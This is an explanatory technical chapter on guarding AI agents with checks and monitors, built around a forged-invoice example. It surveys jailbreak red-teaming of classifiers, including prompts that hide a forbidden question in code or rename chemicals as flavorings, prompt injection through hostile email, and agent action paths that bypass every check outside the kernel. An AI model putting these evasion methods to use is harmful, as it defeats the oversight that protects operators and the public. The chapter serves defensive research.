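AgentTrust, Yang's checking layer, allows a direct comparison of rules and a model judge. Before a command runs, AgentTrust rewrites it in several ways to undo common disguises, such as storing the delete command's name in a variable and then calling the variable. It checks every version against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules and keeps the most severe verdict, which can be allow, warn, block or review.

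Yang tested AgentTrust and several alternatives on 630 commands and other actions, about 55% of them dangerous. The alternatives included DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, with a short prompt asking for a verdict, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling conversations, using the same model. In the table, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action, and a miss is "allow" or "warn" on an action that AgentTrust should have blocked.

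| Check | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.03 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.04 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 4,315 ms |
| AgentTrust rules, then DeepSeek-V3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 8.6 ms |

Yang writes that AgentTrust did best on every measure, but the model judge missed far fewer dangerous actions than the rules did. The model judge also blocked routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project's policies. Using both catches nearly all dangerous actions but raises more false alarms.

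The 8.6 ms in the last row understates the delay in ordinary use. The combined system consults the judge only when the rules have not already blocked an action. In this test, the rules blocked about half of the actions immediately, and the others took about 1.6 seconds on average. In a company where nearly all actions are honest, nearly all of them would take that long.

The error rates for the rules are probably optimistic too. Yang assigned the labels alone, and when the 630 examples revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the example in the test. The paper also gives two figures for the rules' overall accuracy on this set, 96.7% and 95.4%. The step that undoes disguises does seem to help, since the share of misses rose from 6.4% to 15.7% without it. AgentTrust also includes a detector for attacks spread over several steps, but every test was a single action, so the results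 don't show whether that detector works.

A general judge of this kind would do little to protect the invoice assistant. A transfer of €1,840 to a business account looks routine, and checking for dangerous commands would not reveal that the account belongs to a thief.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against a different attacker, a user who tries to get dangerous information out of a chatbot. The user writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model generates it.

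The researchers tested two systems, and their results are easy to confuse. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for finding one. After what the researchers estimate was more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this system refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

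The second system used smaller classifiers and more examples of permitted content, and it covered chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with kinds of automated jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. This small rise in refusals was not measured on the system that underwent the long human test. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug-bounty program for the first generation of classifiers.

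Further attacks exposed a weakness in reading prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt looked like ordinary code. An attacker could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked like cookery. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. An answer about flavorings is harmless by itself, but not when the prompt has told the model to use that word for chemicals.

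The exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers and cost 50% more than the old pair. To recover the expense, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

`c₁ + e·c₂`

The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the two together used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The researchers then replaced the first stage with a probe of the guarded model's internal activity, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic, and total compute fell by a further factor of eight.

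| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

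The saving in computation is large and well documented, but the other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The robustness result in the last row rests on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, there would have been about 3.7, and if the attempts were independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the target questions changed partway through.

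A company that rents its model can build an exchange classifier and a cascade, but not the probe, which needs access to the model's internals.

Such a company's payment check does better with the purchase order and the register as context than with the email. A payment to an account means the same thing whatever the email said, and if the checker reads the email, the attacker can use it to manipulate a second model. A classifier that checks a chatbot's answers does need the prompt as well, because an answer may make no sense without it.

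### Shields before and after the choice

So far the output check has only blocked things. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a check may also have to supply an action, since a car heading for a cliff can't just do nothing. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this kind of check a shield. It can come before the agent's choice, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces the chosen action if that action is unsafe.

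With the fraudulent invoice, the payment assistant might have four options:

- pay the account on the invoice
- pay the account in the register
- hold the invoice for an employee
- refuse it

Under the rule "pay only registered accounts", a shield before the choice removes the first option and leaves the other three. A developer can build this into the tool by having `pay` accept a supplier number and look up the account itself, so the model cannot specify an unregistered one. A shield after the choice lets the assistant request payment to the thief's account, then substitutes a different action.

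A good shield also has to account for the later effects of an action. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 liters. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because the next three seconds could add 6. Now suppose the company's balance must never fall below €10,000, it holds €41,000 today, and €30,000 in wages goes out tomorrow. If it pays €1,840 today, the balance will drop to €9,160 tomorrow. A shield would therefore hold the payment, even though it would pass a check on today's balance.

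To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. They first find W, the set of situations from which the agent can always keep to the rule, whatever the environment does. In situation g, after observation o, the safe actions are those that lead to a situation in W:

`safe(g, o) = { a : next(g, o, a) ∈ W }`

This requires a model of how the environment can behave. The model can be crude as long as it leaves out nothing that can happen. If wages are higher than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

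Within those limits, each shield position guarantees something besides safety, according to *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which extends shields to systems with timing constraints. A shield placed before the choice offers every safe action, and one placed after it intervenes only when safety would otherwise be in danger. Placing the shield after the choice is practical for a rented model because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the agent's behavior can already be fixed and the agent need not know about the shield. An agent that is still learning may keep proposing the unsafe action, which a later section discusses.

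In this design, the shield may replace an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one fixed in advance, or the agent may submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The shield chooses an action outside the list only if every action on it is unsafe.

Neither source guarantees a sensible payment. Paying the registered account satisfies the rule, but if the invoice is fake and nobody delivered the goods, the company pays the real supplier for nothing. The ranked list has a worse problem, because the model that wrote it has read the attacker's email. If the email suggests confirming the company's own bank details by reply, the model may list that second, and a rule about payments would let it pass. For an assistant like this one, the developer should probably set the replacement in advance to the option that is easiest to undo, which is to hold the invoice.

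### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

A common objection to using one model to check another is that both may fail on the same cases. Suppose the procedure approves a fraud with probability p, the checker misses it with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures. The fraud then gets through with probability

`p·q + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))`

If p and q are both 5% and the failures are independent, 0.25% of frauds get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% get through, about ten times as many.

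Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. These results come from benchmark questions, so they don't show how often an attack that fools one model will also fool its checker, but they are evidence against treating a second model's judgment as independent.

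The usual reply is that the checker only has to decide whether one answer or action is acceptable, and developers can train it for that alone. The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested gives this some support, because they built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers were guarding. On a sample of prompts from the human test, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own safety training. Adding the classifier on prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers reduced it to 0.5%. A model and a checker built from it can evidently fail on different cases. However, the system also refused nearly half of all requests, which must account for some of the improvement.

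The information a checker reads may matter more than which model does the checking. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied this question for payments by giving different records to small language models from several families. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved came through one of the records and fooled only the checkers that read that record. Requiring approval from readers of at least two different records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer honest payments.

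Attacks meant to block correct payments affected a wider range of checkers. If the paying agent wrote a note claiming that a supplier was under investigation, checkers could refuse a correct payment whichever record they had read. Hiding such notes from the checkers removed nearly all of the effect. Even so, no way of combining the small models' verdicts withstood every attack in the test until Zanolini added a program that compares fields by fixed rules, which persuasive text cannot influence.

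A second language model that reads the same email therefore adds little protection against the forged invoice. The register lookup adds more because it fails for different reasons. But a fixed rule like this needs a record to compare against, and sometimes no record exists. Whether a consultant really did the invoiced work is a matter of judgment, so the company needs a model or a person with access to evidence that the consultant didn't write.

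## Which rules a check at the boundary can enforce

The register lookup checks one payment at a time. A company will also want rules that span several actions, such as a daily spending limit or a ban on paying the same invoice twice. It may even want rules about what should eventually happen, for example that the assistant pays every honest supplier. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which of these rules a monitor at the boundary can enforce, depending on whether it can only stop the agent or can also drop, delay and add actions.

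### Runs and safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that an agent takes. One run of the invoice assistant might be:

`read(mail 1), pay(A, 1840), read(mail 2), pay(B, 920)`

A run may also be infinite, which is a convenient way to describe an assistant that nobody plans to switch off. A rule divides the possible runs into allowed and forbidden ones. It is a safety property if every forbidden run begins with a finite stretch that already breaks the rule beyond repair. If P is the set of allowed runs and σ[..i] is the first i actions of a run σ, this means

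`σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, no run that begins with σ[..i] is in P`

"Never pay out more than €5,000 in a day" is a safety property, because once a payment exceeds the limit, no later action can undo the violation. "Safety" is purely a technical term here, so "never send an email on a Tuesday" is also a safety property. "Pay every honest supplier eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that some continuation of the run can always satisfy it. Even if the paper supplier has waited a year, the assistant could still pay tomorrow, so no finite part of the run proves a violation.

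### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both belong to this class. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single run. The rule must therefore be a condition that each run meets or fails by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
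2. The monitor has no information about future actions. If the actions so far break the rule, it has to stop the program even though a later action might put things right, because the program could end before taking that action. A rule that forbids some stretch of a run must therefore also forbid every run that begins with it.
3. A monitor that rejects a run has to do so after a finite number of actions.

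Together, these conditions mean that every forbidden run has a finite beginning after which every continuation is also forbidden. Rules of this kind are called safety properties.

Schneider describes the monitor as a state machine, which he calls a security automaton. For the spending limit, the state is the total paid so far today. Each payment request moves the machine to a new total unless that total would exceed €5,000. In that case, the machine has no next state and the monitor stops the assistant. Enforcing some safety properties requires memory that grows without limit, but Schneider sees no reason to expect this of the policies real systems use.

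Several such monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the company can write the spending limit and the register rule separately and test each by itself. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it, though it may block many legitimate runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that stops the assistant before its first action enforces the spending limit but blocks every legitimate run.

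A halting monitor therefore can't make the assistant do its job. Schneider's example is a seller whose customer has paid. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

### Rules that compare several runs

Rules about information flow fail at the first step of the argument. Suppose the company doesn't want suppliers to learn how much money it has. A supplier asks by email whether it will be paid by Friday. The assistant looks up the bank balance, which is €41,000, and answers yes.

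If the assistant always answers yes, the supplier has learned nothing about the balance. If it would have answered no with €400 in the bank, the supplier now knows that the company has cash. The run is the same in both cases, so no condition on single runs can distinguish them. A monitor would have to compare the run with others that never took place.

A monitor can, however, enforce a stricter rule. One of Schneider's automata has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and permits no outgoing messages in the second. A similar monitor for the assistant would block all email once the assistant has looked up the balance. That prevents the leak, but it also blocks the answer of an assistant that always says yes, even though that answer reveals nothing about the balance. According to Schneider, every monitor of this class that is said to prevent information flow actually enforces a stricter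 rule of this sort. The monitor described earlier, which withdraws a tool once the agent has read untrusted content, also blocks some harmless actions along with the harmful ones.

### Dropping, adding and holding actions

Stopping the assistant because it requested the same payment twice would leave the rest of the mailbox unread. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can change the sequence of actions instead of just ending it. They define four machines:

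- A truncation automaton lets each action through or halts the agent, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the agent continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the agent or add actions of its own, but it can't drop any.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

Each suits a different payment rule:

| Monitor | Rule | The assistant requests | The monitor carries out |
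|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Pay at most €5,000 a day | Three payments of €1,840 | Two payments, then a halt |
| Suppression | Pay each invoice once | pay A, pay A, pay B | pay A, pay B |
| Insertion | Write a log entry before each payment | pay A | log A, pay A |
| Edit | Hold each payment until its approval arrives | pay A, pay B; a manager then approves A | pay A, once the approval arrives |

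The suppression automaton needs a list of the invoices already paid. The edit automaton needs a list of the payments it is holding, and in the example, payment B stays on that list.

Whether the extra abilities let a monitor enforce more rules depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues require that everything the monitor carries out obeys the rule, and that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule by replacing every run with the same harmless one.

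In the strictest version, the monitor has to let each action of a valid run through before it processes the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that under this condition all four machines enforce exactly the safety properties, if the agent can take any actions in any order. This is because a monitor has to change a run as soon as it breaks the rule, which spoils any run that a later action would have made valid. The spending limit, the ban on duplicates and the log rule are all safety properties, so a halting monitor could enforce each of them. Suppression and insertion are still useful for these rules because they let the assistant keep working.

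An edit automaton can enforce more rules if it is allowed to delay actions. Take the rule that every payment needs an approval, which may arrive before or after the assistant requests the payment. A request without an approval breaks the rule, but a later approval repairs it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A truncation automaton must either let the payment through, though the approval may never come, or halt the assistant, which may end a run that a later approval would have made valid. An edit automaton withholds the payment and releases it when the approval arrives. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market in which customers take apples and pay for them in either order, and the monitor completes the sale only when the customer has done both.

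For runs that end, a monitor can enforce any rule that a program can check. It withholds each step until the run so far is valid, then releases the steps it has withheld. If the run never becomes valid again, only its longest valid beginning takes effect. Databases use the same idea when they record the steps of a transaction and commit them together.

Infinite runs are harder, because the monitor might wait forever. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that edit automata can still enforce what it calls renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far is valid at infinitely many points. All safety properties qualify, and so do some rules that are not safety properties. The approval rule is an example if the assistant handles one invoice at a time, because the run is then valid after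 each approval.

If the assistant always requests a new payment before the previous approval arrives, there may never be a moment when every payment has its approval. A monitor that waits for such a moment would then never release any payments. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with programs that keep opening new resources before closing the old ones. In practice, the company can have the monitor track each payment separately, since the order of two independent payments rarely matters. This solution is not covered by the theorem about renewal properties, which requires the monitor to reproduce a valid run exactly.

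A monitor can also enforce more rules if its designer knows something about the agent. For example, if the payment tool's code always files a receipt after paying, a monitor for the rule "every payment has a receipt" can let a payment through before the receipt exists. Ligatti and colleagues prove that when earlier analysis of a program has ruled out the runs a truncation automaton could not handle, even that automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

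A monitor can't hold or insert every action. It can hold an action only if the agent can continue without the action's real result. If the assistant emails a supplier to confirm new bank details, the monitor can't hold the email until the assistant acts on the reply, because the supplier can't reply to an email it hasn't received. Delay can also change what an action does, as with a currency purchase at today's rate. A monitor also can't insert a payment if it lacks the key that signs payments.

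In the formal model, a held action looks to the agent as if it succeeded. That is risky for payments, because the agent might tell a supplier that the money is on its way. A payment tool would do better to return "pending".

### Actions a monitor can only observe

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, since nothing can undo the violation if an invoice is still unpaid when day 30 ends. But the monitor cannot prevent that violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider noticed this problem and pointed out that it disappears if the deadline counts the program's own steps, because halting the program then stops the count.

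In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built a theory around the difference between controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and actions it can only observe. Clock ticks are only observable, and for many systems so are an administrator's changes to people's permissions.

In one of their examples, a rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins until the three units have passed. Another rule requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. If three units pass without a delivery, the rule still holds, so the monitor doesn't intervene. The rule is broken when the fourth unit passes, and the monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

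For the invoice assistant, the first example is like the rule "make no payment to a supplier for three days after its bank details change". The company can enforce this rule without controlling the change. The second is like the 30-day deadline.

Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every forbidden run has a finite beginning that is beyond repair and ends with a controllable action.
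- An algorithm can decide whether a given finite stretch could still grow into an allowed run.
- The rule allows the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet.

Schneider's theorem gives only a necessary condition, while these three are also sufficient, so a developer can use them to test whether a rule is enforceable before building a monitor for it. If the rule is a finite-state machine, a program can run this test, although it may take very long for large rules. If the machine also has a stack, which lets a rule demand that an agent undo its steps in reverse order, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

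A wrapper can control the assistant's payments and outgoing emails if it sits in front of the tools that send them. It can at best observe the arrival of a hostile email, an employee's edit to the supplier register or a failure at the bank, and it cannot even observe changes inside the model.

A monitor that can insert actions might enforce the deadline by making the payment itself on day 29. The theorem of Basin and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers monitors that can only halt the system. But such a monitor would need the bank credentials and would decide without the assistant whether to pay, so the company would have to trust it as much as it trusts `approve`.

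### Duties the agent still owes

A halting monitor can't force the assistant to pay an approved invoice, but it can enforce the rule "Never finish while an approved invoice is unpaid" by blocking the assistant from declaring its work finished. This works because the rule is a safety property and finishing is a controllable action.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that must follow a company's procedural manual. MENTOR refuses an agent's request to finish while any duty is open, meaning that the duty applies to the current task and the agent has not yet fulfilled it. It also suggests a next step, because an agent that receives only refusals may keep repeating the same blocked call.

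Before any task begins, a language model translates the manual into formal rules. A second model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program reports where the rules and the labels disagree. The translator then revises the rules or contests the label, and a third model settles what remains in dispute. For the invoice assistant, two of the resulting rules might be:

`(not pay(x)) W checked(x)`

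`F (paid(x) or referred(x))`

W stands for "weak until". The first rule forbids paying invoice x until the assistant has checked it against the register, and forbids paying it at all if the check never happens. F stands for "eventually", so the second rule requires the assistant to pay the invoice or refer it to an employee before finishing. MENTOR tracks each invoice separately, so a check on one does not permit payment of another.

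A program turns these rules into a game between the agent and its environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do for their shields. At each point, it marks calls that would break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that bring an open duty closer to completion. A solver checks call arguments, such as amounts and names.

When the agent requests a call, ordinary code looks up these marks. If the call is blocked, the agent receives the relevant passage of the manual and a suggested alternative. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities for each token, MENTOR can also give zero probability to tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raise the probability of tokens that lead to useful ones.

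Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks for four open models on 51 banking and 39 healthcare tasks from AgentOrca, another research group's benchmark.

| Agent | Banking: no shield | Advice as text | Changed token probabilities | Healthcare: no shield | Advice as text | Changed token probabilities |
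|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |

The weaker agents gained most, and the text version did better throughout. But on MANTRA, a benchmark that Anand and colleagues built themselves, the text version sometimes did little for Llama 3.1, and changing the token probabilities helped more. Two commercial models also improved on MANTRA. Across its four domains, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

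Guards that only block calls did much worse. On MANTRA's Operations domain, Gemma 4 succeeded on 51% of tasks with no guard, 72% with MENTOR's advice, and 28% with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call. If compliance includes finishing the task, a wrapper that blocks calls can evidently leave an agent less compliant than it would be without one.

MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than its formal rules suggest. After a preset number of calls, it lets the agent finish even if some duties are unfulfilled. Agreement on the sample runs does not prove that the formal rules match the manual, and translating the manual into those rules needs a strong model. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, and compliance dropped with weaker models. At run time, another language model, called the labeler, converts the task and any free text from tools into fixed labels. A hostile invoice could mislead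 the labeler, and these benchmarks measure compliance with procedures, not resistance to attacks.

### Actions that never reach the check

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action. Schneider warns that a rule such as "send nothing after reading a file" works only if its definition of sending includes every way the program can send a message. There may be many, some of them obscure.

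The guardscope study by Toyoda and colleagues tests this assumption for agents. For each of its 15 paths and eight placements, it determines from the design whether the action would encounter a check. The "harness" in the table is the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls.

| Placement of the check | Paths checked, of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
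| Gateway in front of web-based tool servers | 1 | Tool requests |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Tool requests |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | Tool requests |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Rule engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
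| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses, process history |

These counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on how a company connects its components, such as calls by a second agent doing work the first delegated to it. Blocking direct network access also closes one path without checking it.

Besides the scheduled job and the background process mentioned earlier, three other paths avoid every check outside the kernel:

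- a file or network operation that a tool's code performs directly, without a separate tool call
- a request to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on it or passes it on
- a request that a tool server sends back into the harness

Combining several placements outside the kernel doesn't help, because these five paths cross none of them. A kernel control is also incomplete, because it checks a scheduled job only if the job, when it runs, performs an operation that the control monitors.

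To test the predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software, without a language model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the log of the control under test. Before each run, they confirmed that the control was working by checking that it refused a forbidden action.

Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. ActPlane, the kernel control in the study, checked seven of those eight actions, missing one network message, and none of the tool calls. The figure of 13 paths in the table is therefore an upper limit that ActPlane did not reach. The two setups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

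The tests covered four paths, and only one of them, the direct file or network operation, is among the five that avoid every check outside the kernel. The list of fifteen paths came out of discussions between the researchers and two AI models, and it may well be incomplete. An action counts as "checked" if it met a check, even if that check allowed something it should have blocked.

In the invoice assistant, a kernel control can detect that a process is connecting to the bank, but it can't read the account number in the request, so it can't apply the register rule. It can enforce the cruder safety property that only the payment tool may connect to the bank. The register lookup then belongs in the payment tool, which can read the account number.

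## Why the decision procedure must return more than yes or no

The register lookup works in the payment tool because a payment request contains an account number. But `approve`, which decides whether to make a payment, returns only true or false, so a check placed directly after it would have almost no information to check.

### What a check can do with one bit

Take a check that receives only the boolean, has no memory and returns a boolean of its own. It must assign one of two outputs to each of two inputs, so there are 2² = 4 possible rules:

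| Rule | When `approve` returns true | When `approve` returns false |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | true | false |
| Flip | false | true |
| Always yes | true | true |
| Always no | false | false |

Passing the answer on changes nothing. Flipping it means paying the frauds that `approve` caught and refusing the honest suppliers. The last two rules don't depend on `approve`'s answer.

If the check may also withhold an answer, it has three possible outputs for each of its two inputs, which gives 3² = 9 rules. The most useful of the new rules withholds every true and passes every false, so an employee reviews each payment before it goes out. That is safe, but the company could have arranged the same review without a check. Another new rule withholds every false, which would help an honest supplier who has changed banks but would not stop any fraud.

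None of the nine rules can separate a forged invoice that `approve` accepted from an honest one that it accepted. For any such check c and any two invoices x and y,

`D(x) = D(y) ⇒ c(D(x)) = c(D(y))`

If `approve` returns true for 1,000 invoices and three of them are forged, an output check that sees only this result must treat all 1,000 alike. A check with memory could count approvals and block any beyond 50 a day, which limits the loss but doesn't identify the forgeries.

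The company could give the check the invoice as well. The check could then tell the two kinds apart, but it would have to work out for itself who is asking for money, for which order and into which account. If it does enough of this work, it becomes a second `approve` that reads the same hostile text.

A check that compares one account number with the register repeats only a small part of the decision. But if the check has to find that number in the invoice, and the invoice contains two, it may look up the registered one while the assistant pays the other. The company avoids this if the procedure returns the account number it will pay.

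The right details can make an answer much easier to check than to find. For example, a checker told only that 8,051 is not prime must search for a factor, but one who is also given "83 × 97" can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Some decisions have no such compact evidence. No field in a record would prove that a consultant's advice was worth its price, for instance. A check therefore needs a richer result to do more than the nine rules allow without repeating some of the decision, but even a richer result may not be enough.

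### Boolean blindness

Programmers call this loss of detail boolean blindness. In *Boolean Blindness*, the programming languages researcher Robert Harper, writing as Abstract Type, credits the phrase to Dan Licata. Harper argues that a boolean carries no information beyond its value, so whoever uses it has to remember where it came from to know what it means.

Harper's example is a function that adds two whole numbers, x and y. If x is zero, the function returns y. Otherwise it computes the number before x, adds y to that, and adds one. The test for zero reduces everything known about x to one bit. The routine that computes the number before x usually doesn't receive the result of that test, so it has to test x again. Harper's alternative is to match x against two forms, zero or one more than some number x′. Matching the second form gives the program x′, so it needs no further test.

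`approve` has the same fault. It must find an account number, an order and an amount to reach a sound answer, but it then discards all three, so later code has to recover them.

A bare true or false is also easy to misread. Tuegel (2019), in *Code smell*, admits that he can never remember whether true means "keep" or "discard" in the standard `filter` function, since people use filters both to collect what passes through, like coffee, and to collect what is caught, like gold. In a payment system, true from `approve` means "pay" and true from a fraud detector means "don't pay", so a developer who confuses them builds the flip rule from the table.

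Tuegel prefers to return either nothing or the item to keep, so that the result contains what later code needs. He also warns against making a result too general. A function that may return any number of items for each input allows so many transformations that its purpose becomes unclear. For invoices, the equivalent mistake would be to let `approve` return a paragraph of prose, which holds far more than one bit but which a fixed rule can't do much with.

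### A richer result for the invoice

Suppose the company rewrites `approve` to return a record with six fields:

`{action: pay, amount: 1840.00 EUR, payee: {supplier: 4417, account: ...}, sources: [order 20931, delivery note 388], confidence: 0.96, conditions: [goods received]}`

Each field gives ordinary code something to test, and each test can catch a different wrong payment.

| Field | Check it makes possible | Wrong payment it can catch |
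|---|---|---|
| Action | Send money only if the action is "pay", not "hold", "ask", "refuse" or "none" | A second payment of an invoice that is in order but already settled |
| Amount | Compare it with the sum still open on the order | €18,400 for a €1,840 bill, after a misread decimal point |
| Payee | Look up the account in the supplier register | A transfer to the thief's account |
| Sources | Fetch each document and require at least one from outside the mailbox | Payment for an order that exists only in the supplier's email |
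| Confidence | Hold the payment below a set threshold | A payment based on a blurred scan in which the model guessed a digit |
| Conditions | Hold the payment until the company's records show that each condition is met | Payment for goods that never arrived |

The payment request already included the amount and the payee, but the other fields are new. The rule about sources also needs a reliable record of where each document came from. That record depends on labels that stay attached to the data as it moves, which a later section covers.

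The record also separates refusals that a boolean would treat as the same. For an honest supplier who has changed banks, `approve` can return "ask", with the condition that the supplier confirms the new account by telephone. For a missing purchase order it can return "hold", and for a forgery "refuse". If the note from the supplier who wanted only €920 until the rest of the paper arrives reaches `approve`, the amount field can hold €920, whereas a plain true would have released the full €1,840.

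More checks mean more false alarms. If six checks each wrongly hold 1% of honest payments, independently of one another, about 5.9% will wait for an employee. A company that keeps no delivery records gains little from a condition about deliveries.

### An answer with a measured margin

Research on image classifiers produced an early example of a result that carries its own margin of safety. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a wrapper that turns any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify a picture x, the wrapper makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and takes the most common answer:

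`g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)`

The noise ε changes every pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration of x smaller than

`R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))`

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64.

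With only two classes, the proof is short. An attacker who alters the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that answer A with probability p_A on the original cloud, the one that suffers most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that classifier, the probability of A falls only to

`Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)`

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. This stays above one half, so A stays the most common answer, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). That is the same as R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

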